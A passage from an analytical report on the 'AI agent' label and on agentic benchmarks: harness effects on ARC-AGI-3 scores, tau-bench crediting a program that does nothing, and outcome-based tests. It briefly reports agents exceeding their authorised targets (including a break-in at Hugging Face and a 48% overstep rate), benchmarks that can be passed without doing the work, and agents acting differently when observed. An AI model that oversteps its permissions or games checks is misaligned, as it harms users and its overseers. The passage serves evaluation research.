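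Other experiments have tested similar labels. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) reports two on whether terms such as "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" change how people judge a decision-making system. Yanit (2025), in *When does the “assistant” heuristic work*, ran three on job titles such as "assistant". Neither paper appears to compare "agent" with another name for the same product. Researchers could easily test this by showing three groups of shopkeepers the same refund chatbot, described as an "agent" to one, an "assistant" to another and an "automation" to the third. They could then ask each group which refunds the chatbot would pay without telling them.

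The result would matter in court because "agent" is more like "Autopilot" than "Full Self-Driving" in having a respectable technical meaning that a company could cite in its defense. California's judge did not accept the ambiguity of "Autopilot" as an excuse, but had survey evidence of how people understood Tesla's claims. A case about "AI agent" would need similar evidence.

### A scale, a licence and one task

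The DMV could win its case against Tesla because everyone used the same technical scale, Tesla needed the department's permission to sell cars, and the product performed one physical task. These conditions are mostly absent for AI agents.

The L1 to L5 autonomy scale for agents closely resembles SAE's, but no law refers to it. A carmaker also sets a driving system's level during design, and the driver can't switch a Level 2 car to Level 4, whereas users of many agents can change the level with a setting. A naming rule for agents would probably have to judge a product by its default mode. California's requirement of a new notice when an update adds a feature would be worth adapting to agents, with a notice for each setting that removes a human check.

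No authority licenses companies to sell agents, either. The registration scheme in Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would come closest if the bill passes, but it would cover only some agents.

With driving, a regulator can also simply ask whether a person has to watch the road. An office agent, by contrast, might need no supervision to sort e-mail and a great deal to pay bills, so "works by itself" could be true of the product for one task and false for another. The last column below shows whether the name "autonomous" would mislead a buyer about the need for human checks.

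| Product | One task? | Would "autonomous" mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice bot | Yes | Yes: a clerk has to approve every batch |
| Document chatbot | Yes | Hard to say: it takes no actions that need checking |
| Refund chatbot | Yes | Only about refunds above its limit, which staff decide |
| Shopping browser agent | Roughly: shopping, but on any site | No: it orders and pays without a further check |
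| Coding agent | No | Depends on the settings: a customer could make it ask before each command |

The refund chatbot would be one of the easier products to judge under a rule like California's, because it does one job, its limit is a number, and its records show who decided each refund. But its maker doesn't need a licence to sell it, so a regulator who thought the name was misleading would have to sue the company, as the FTC did with Air AI.

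## Agentic benchmarks: what is being tested

A buyer who distrusts the word "agent" can look instead at test scores, which seem more objective than a product name. Developers publish scores on "agentic" benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a system must carry out, such as winning a game or changing a flight booking. Each score applies to a particular combination of model, scaffold, budget and task set, and changing the scaffold can affect the score more than switching to a rival's model.

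### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of moves for each level among those who finished it. An AI system's score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people.

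In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% (ARC Prize's *Results*) with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The setups differ in what information the model has from earlier requests. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold has to supply any earlier information again. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward, and this arrangement is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's own developer. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the private reasoning that the model generates before each move and condenses a long history into a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. If the model infers that a blue tile probably opens a door, that reasoning is still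 available three moves later under the Provider Adapter harness, but under the Standard harness it is lost unless the model put it in its notes.

OpenAI had raised the problem in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of the next model, GPT-6 Astra, support its explanation. The table shows four of the six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100.

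| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort made little difference, and even the lowest setting scored higher and cost less than the best result on the standard harness. On the standard harness, effort mattered a great deal. The low setting scored far worse than the maximum and cost more. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on the harness and effort setting, so someone quoting a single score could accurately give very different figures.

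The choice of tasks also affects the score. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% in ARC Prize's published results.

### Which setup is fair

In July, ARC Prize defended its standard setup by arguing that comparisons are fair only without provider-specific settings, according to the news site The Decoder. It also wants to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a scaffold for one kind of task. Tests described in an earlier Decoder article provide good evidence for this concern. With a hand-made scaffold, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game environment that the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

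That objection is weaker against OpenAI's two settings, because nobody designed them for puzzle games. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, and trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. An identical setup for everyone can still suit some companies' models better than others.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups because the standard one compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter shows what each can do with its developer's own tools. The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. The standard scores below come from Faisal. The others come from ARC Prize's results table, which lists one score per model, apparently the adapter score for these three.

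| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI leads with the adapter and Anthropic leads without it. The right-hand column is more relevant to a company that plans to use OpenAI's own products, and the left-hand column to one that is building its own scaffold with simple notes for memory.

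Reporting one figure per model also makes progress hard to measure. The results table gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the July score comes from the official harness and the September score from the adapter. The closest like-for-like comparison is between 7.78% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher figure and described the benchmark as saturated. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected, but its headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% in OpenAI's July experiment even with reasoning retention and compaction, though on a different set of games. The adapter raised both models' scores, but only Astra, the better model, came close to 100%.

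A more elaborate scaffold makes it even harder to separate the model's performance from the software's. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where the model could run code. The model wrote its own maze solver, planners and programs for tracking moving guards. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them with the human baseline. By that reasoning, the coding agent from the five test products should be tested with its shell, because without the shell it is a different product.

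### A program that does nothing

A good score on an agentic benchmark doesn't prove that the system did anything. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited tau-bench, which tests how well agents deal with customers while following a company's rules. One of its tasks works like this:

1. A customer asks the agent to cancel a flight and refund the ticket.
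2. The agent should look up the booking, find that the ticket is non-refundable, and refuse.
3. The benchmark's software checks whether the airline's database is in the correct final state. On some tasks, it also checks whether the agent's replies contain a required piece of text.

A program that does nothing leaves the database unchanged, as a correct refusal does, so both pass if the task requires no particular text. If the required text is trivial, such as "4", an agent can pass by sending random replies or all the data it can find. Zhu and colleagues calculated that a program that does nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks.

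The empty program compares even better with agents that attempt the tasks when the measure is reliability. Developers often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* succeed. The empty program scores 38% on both for any *k*, because it does the same thing every time. An agent with a 70% chance of success at each attempt on every airline task would score 0.7⁴, or about 24%, on pass^4, which is lower than the empty program's 38%.

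A program that perceives nothing and acts on nothing fits no definition of "agent", not even Russell and Norvig's. But restricting tau-bench to genuine agents would not have prevented the error, because a genuine agent that failed to answer the customer would still have passed. The fault is in the scoring, which checks the database but not whether the customer received an answer.

To improve its marking, the benchmark could require the agent to look up the booking before it refuses a request, but this would penalise an agent that found the same information another way. Requiring the agent to refuse clearly and give the reason seems safer, because every customer who is refused needs a clear answer and an explanation. The easiest improvement is to publish the empty program's score beside the others, so that readers know an agent may score 38% on the airline tasks without doing anything.

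*$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"; Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a later and much harder benchmark in the same family, tests whether a coding agent can build a customer-service agent for a business. The coding agent has the company's records, existing code and access to a client who knows the requirements, and it must work within limits on running costs. The customer-service agent then has to serve simulated customers that the coding agent has not seen. Across 53 tasks, the best combination passed 23.9% of these simulations. The coding agents tended to search the records superficially, tell the client almost nothing and deliver the first design that ran.

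Shi and colleagues report that best result as "Claude Opus 5 under Claude Code", naming both the model and the scaffold. Their benchmark could still have the old flaw if some simulated customers should be refused and the marking ignores what the agent tells them. A builder could then earn some credit for delivering an agent that never acts.

### Benchmarks without a definition

Bent complains more broadly that several recent benchmarks test components of "agency" without fully defining an agent, so each reflects its creators' unstated assumptions. Bent's minimum requirements would at least determine which systems belong in the comparison.

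One benchmark in Lassiter and Bent's survey shows how broadly the label "agent" can be applied. The Massive Multitask Agent Understanding benchmark measures understanding, reasoning, planning, problem-solving and self-correction, but it doesn't test systems in interactive environments. These skills are useful to an agent, but a model could do well without acting on an environment. A buyer who saw only the benchmark's name might expect evidence about actions.

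Lassiter and Bent's remedy is the Agent Compendium, a public online resource from September 2026. It sorts existing tests and measurements under Bent's five dimensions. Under environmental interaction, for example, they include a measure of navigation called SPL, or success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ × *ℓ*ᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, *ℓ*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of trips, *S*ᵢ is 1 if trip *i* reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't, *ℓ*ᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and *p*ᵢ is the distance the agent travelled. For example, a robot vacuum might try three times to return to a charger 10 metres away. It takes the shortest route on the first trip, reaches the charger after 20 metres on the second, and gets stuck on the third. It scores 1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.5.

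The same part of the survey includes the Tool Dexterity Index for software that calls tools. An agent gets 1 point for the best use of a tool, loses 1 for misuse and loses half a point for ignoring a better tool. The index is the total divided by the number of opportunities. If, in ten opportunities, the refund chatbot used the right tool six times, misused one twice and overlooked a better one twice, it would score (6 − 2 − 1) / 10, or 0.3.

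These measures are more informative than a claim that a product is agentic, but the dimensions are too broad to produce comparable grades. The vacuum's 0.5 and the chatbot's 0.3 are both scores for environmental interaction, yet ranking the two products by them would make no sense. Lassiter and Bent cite a warning about a similar problem within spatial reasoning, where an agent trained for centimetre-scale tasks such as surgical stitching will fail at kilometre-scale ones such as urban planning. The Compendium is therefore most useful as a catalogue from which an evaluator can pick a test that fits a particular product.

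Sorting measures by dimension doesn't correct scoring errors either. MultiCAT-Bench, another set of tool-use tests in the survey, counts a response as correct if the task needed no tool and the agent called none. This is reasonable, since unnecessary calls can be expensive or harmful. But as in tau-bench, a program that never acts will earn credit on every such task, so its score depends on how many of them the designers included.

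The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2025, concentrates on how people run the tests. Lassiter and Bent describe three components:

- a common harness that runs agents through nine existing benchmarks, on websites, scientific research, programming and customer service;
- a regularly updated leaderboard that compares agents on several measures, because their costs vary with the text they generate and the scaffold around them;
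- automated analysis of agents' logs, to detect shortcuts that raise a score without doing the work.

"Harness" here means software for testing agents built in different ways, so it can standardise the test without forcing every agent to use the same scaffold. ARC Prize uses the word slightly differently, since its harnesses supply the model's memory.

Log analysis would also identify the empty program, because its log would contain no actions. Reporting costs would reveal another kind of misleading result, in which an agent beats another by a point or two but spends ten times as much.

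Lassiter and Bent object that the leaderboard's benchmarks measure specific abilities, such as solving competitive programming problems, rather than the components of agenticness. This may not matter to a buyer choosing a coding agent, who needs to know whether it can fix the company's software. A grade for temporal coherence would be a poor substitute for that information.

### Judging only the result

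There is a good case for ignoring definitions of "agent". If a test specifies a useful result and checks it properly, it doesn't matter whether an agent, a script or a long prompt produced the result.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI systems real freelance projects that people had paid for and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best system scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Readers can understand that change without deciding what counts as an agent. A program that did nothing would score zero, because an empty submission is never as good as the professional's work.

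This approach answers much of Bent's complaint. Two research groups can disagree about the word "agent" and still agree on which projects a client would accept. They need to report the scaffold and the budget, because a client who buys the same model without that scaffold and budget may get worse work.

A finished product leaves some questions open, however, especially whether the agent stayed within its permissions. The shopping browser agent might buy the right kettle with a card its user had told it not to use, and a test that checked only the order would count this as a success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra extremely good at hard problems but bad at working out what its user wanted. The games in ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 100%, can't test for that weakness because they have fixed goals and no user.

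Evaluators can directly test whether an agent stays within its authorisation. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built an evaluation in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and can go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The evaluation still measures results, but it counts staying within limits as one of them. OpenAI chose the scenarios, so the 0% shows an improvement in those situations but does not establish that Astra will respect every limit elsewhere.

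Different benchmarks can also reward opposite behaviour. Mowshowitz quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose GDPx benchmark gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from health and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. On a benchmark where nobody can answer, an agent that stops to ask may fail to finish. To score well on both, a developer has to build an agent that behaves differently depending on whether anyone is there. Mowshowitz, who considers the model rather misaligned, takes the result as a sign that such measures need work.

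### Choosing the products and the setup

Even a perfect test of results doesn't determine which systems have to take it. If a law required independent tests for every "AI agent", people would again dispute whether the refund chatbot plans and so counts as an agent. A rule based on what a system is permitted to do would avoid that dispute.

A law that required safety tests for any model scoring above, say, 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have to specify the setup, because GPT-6.2 Astra would be well above that line on one setup and well below it on the other. A company would then have a reason to lobby for the setup on which its models do worst, to avoid the tests.

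The right setup depends on the purpose of the test. An official who wants to know how dangerous a model could become needs the best score it can get with a good scaffold, because a criminal would use a good one too. The EU's code of practice for model providers takes this approach. In July, an official relying on ARC Prize's 7.8% would have seriously underestimated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do in such games. A buyer who wants to know whether a product is reliable needs the score of that product with the memory, tools and approval steps it has when sold, because a score from a better scaffold in the laboratory would make the buyer too confident.

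In its January 2026 notice, NIST counts the scaffold as part of an agent system, which supports testing the whole product. However, the AI Agent Index found agent-specific system cards for only four of 30 products. NIST has promised consumers security evaluations, and it will face the same choice as ARC Prize between using a common setup and using each developer's own. Consumers buy finished products, so results from the developer's own setup matter more to them, but ideally NIST would report results from the common setup too.

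ARC Prize's testing policy is a useful example of what to publish. For each run, ARC Prize records the model's name, reasoning level and limit on the amount of text. For its public tests, it also releases the outputs, running times, costs and scores on individual tasks. An evaluator of commercial agents would need to add the agent's tools, its permissions and the points at which a person can step in.

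The table suggests a test for each of the five products, and a case in which a badly marked version would reward doing nothing.

| Product | A test that fits it | When doing nothing might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice bot | Invoices in the expected format, then a few after a screen has changed | When every invoice lacks a value and should go to a clerk, if the test checks only the accounts |
| Document chatbot | Questions about the company's own documents, including some they can't answer | When the documents hold no answer and the test counts silence as honesty |
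| Refund chatbot | Valid, invalid and fraudulent requests, through its real payment interface and with its real limit | When it should refuse the refund |
| Shopping browser agent | Orders on unfamiliar sites, some with hidden instructions, using the same approval step as the product | When nothing on sale meets the user's request |
| Coding agent | Long tasks with the same shell access, and a check for files it shouldn't have changed | When the safe response is to leave the software alone |

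The last four products could all run on GPT-6.2 Astra, and their makers could all truthfully advertise a model that scored 100% on an agentic benchmark. That score would be almost irrelevant to the refund chatbot, because its model might have only one tool, no private reasoning from earlier messages and no summary of a long conversation. A shop would learn more by testing the chatbot on 200 of its own past refund requests for which it already knows the correct decisions.
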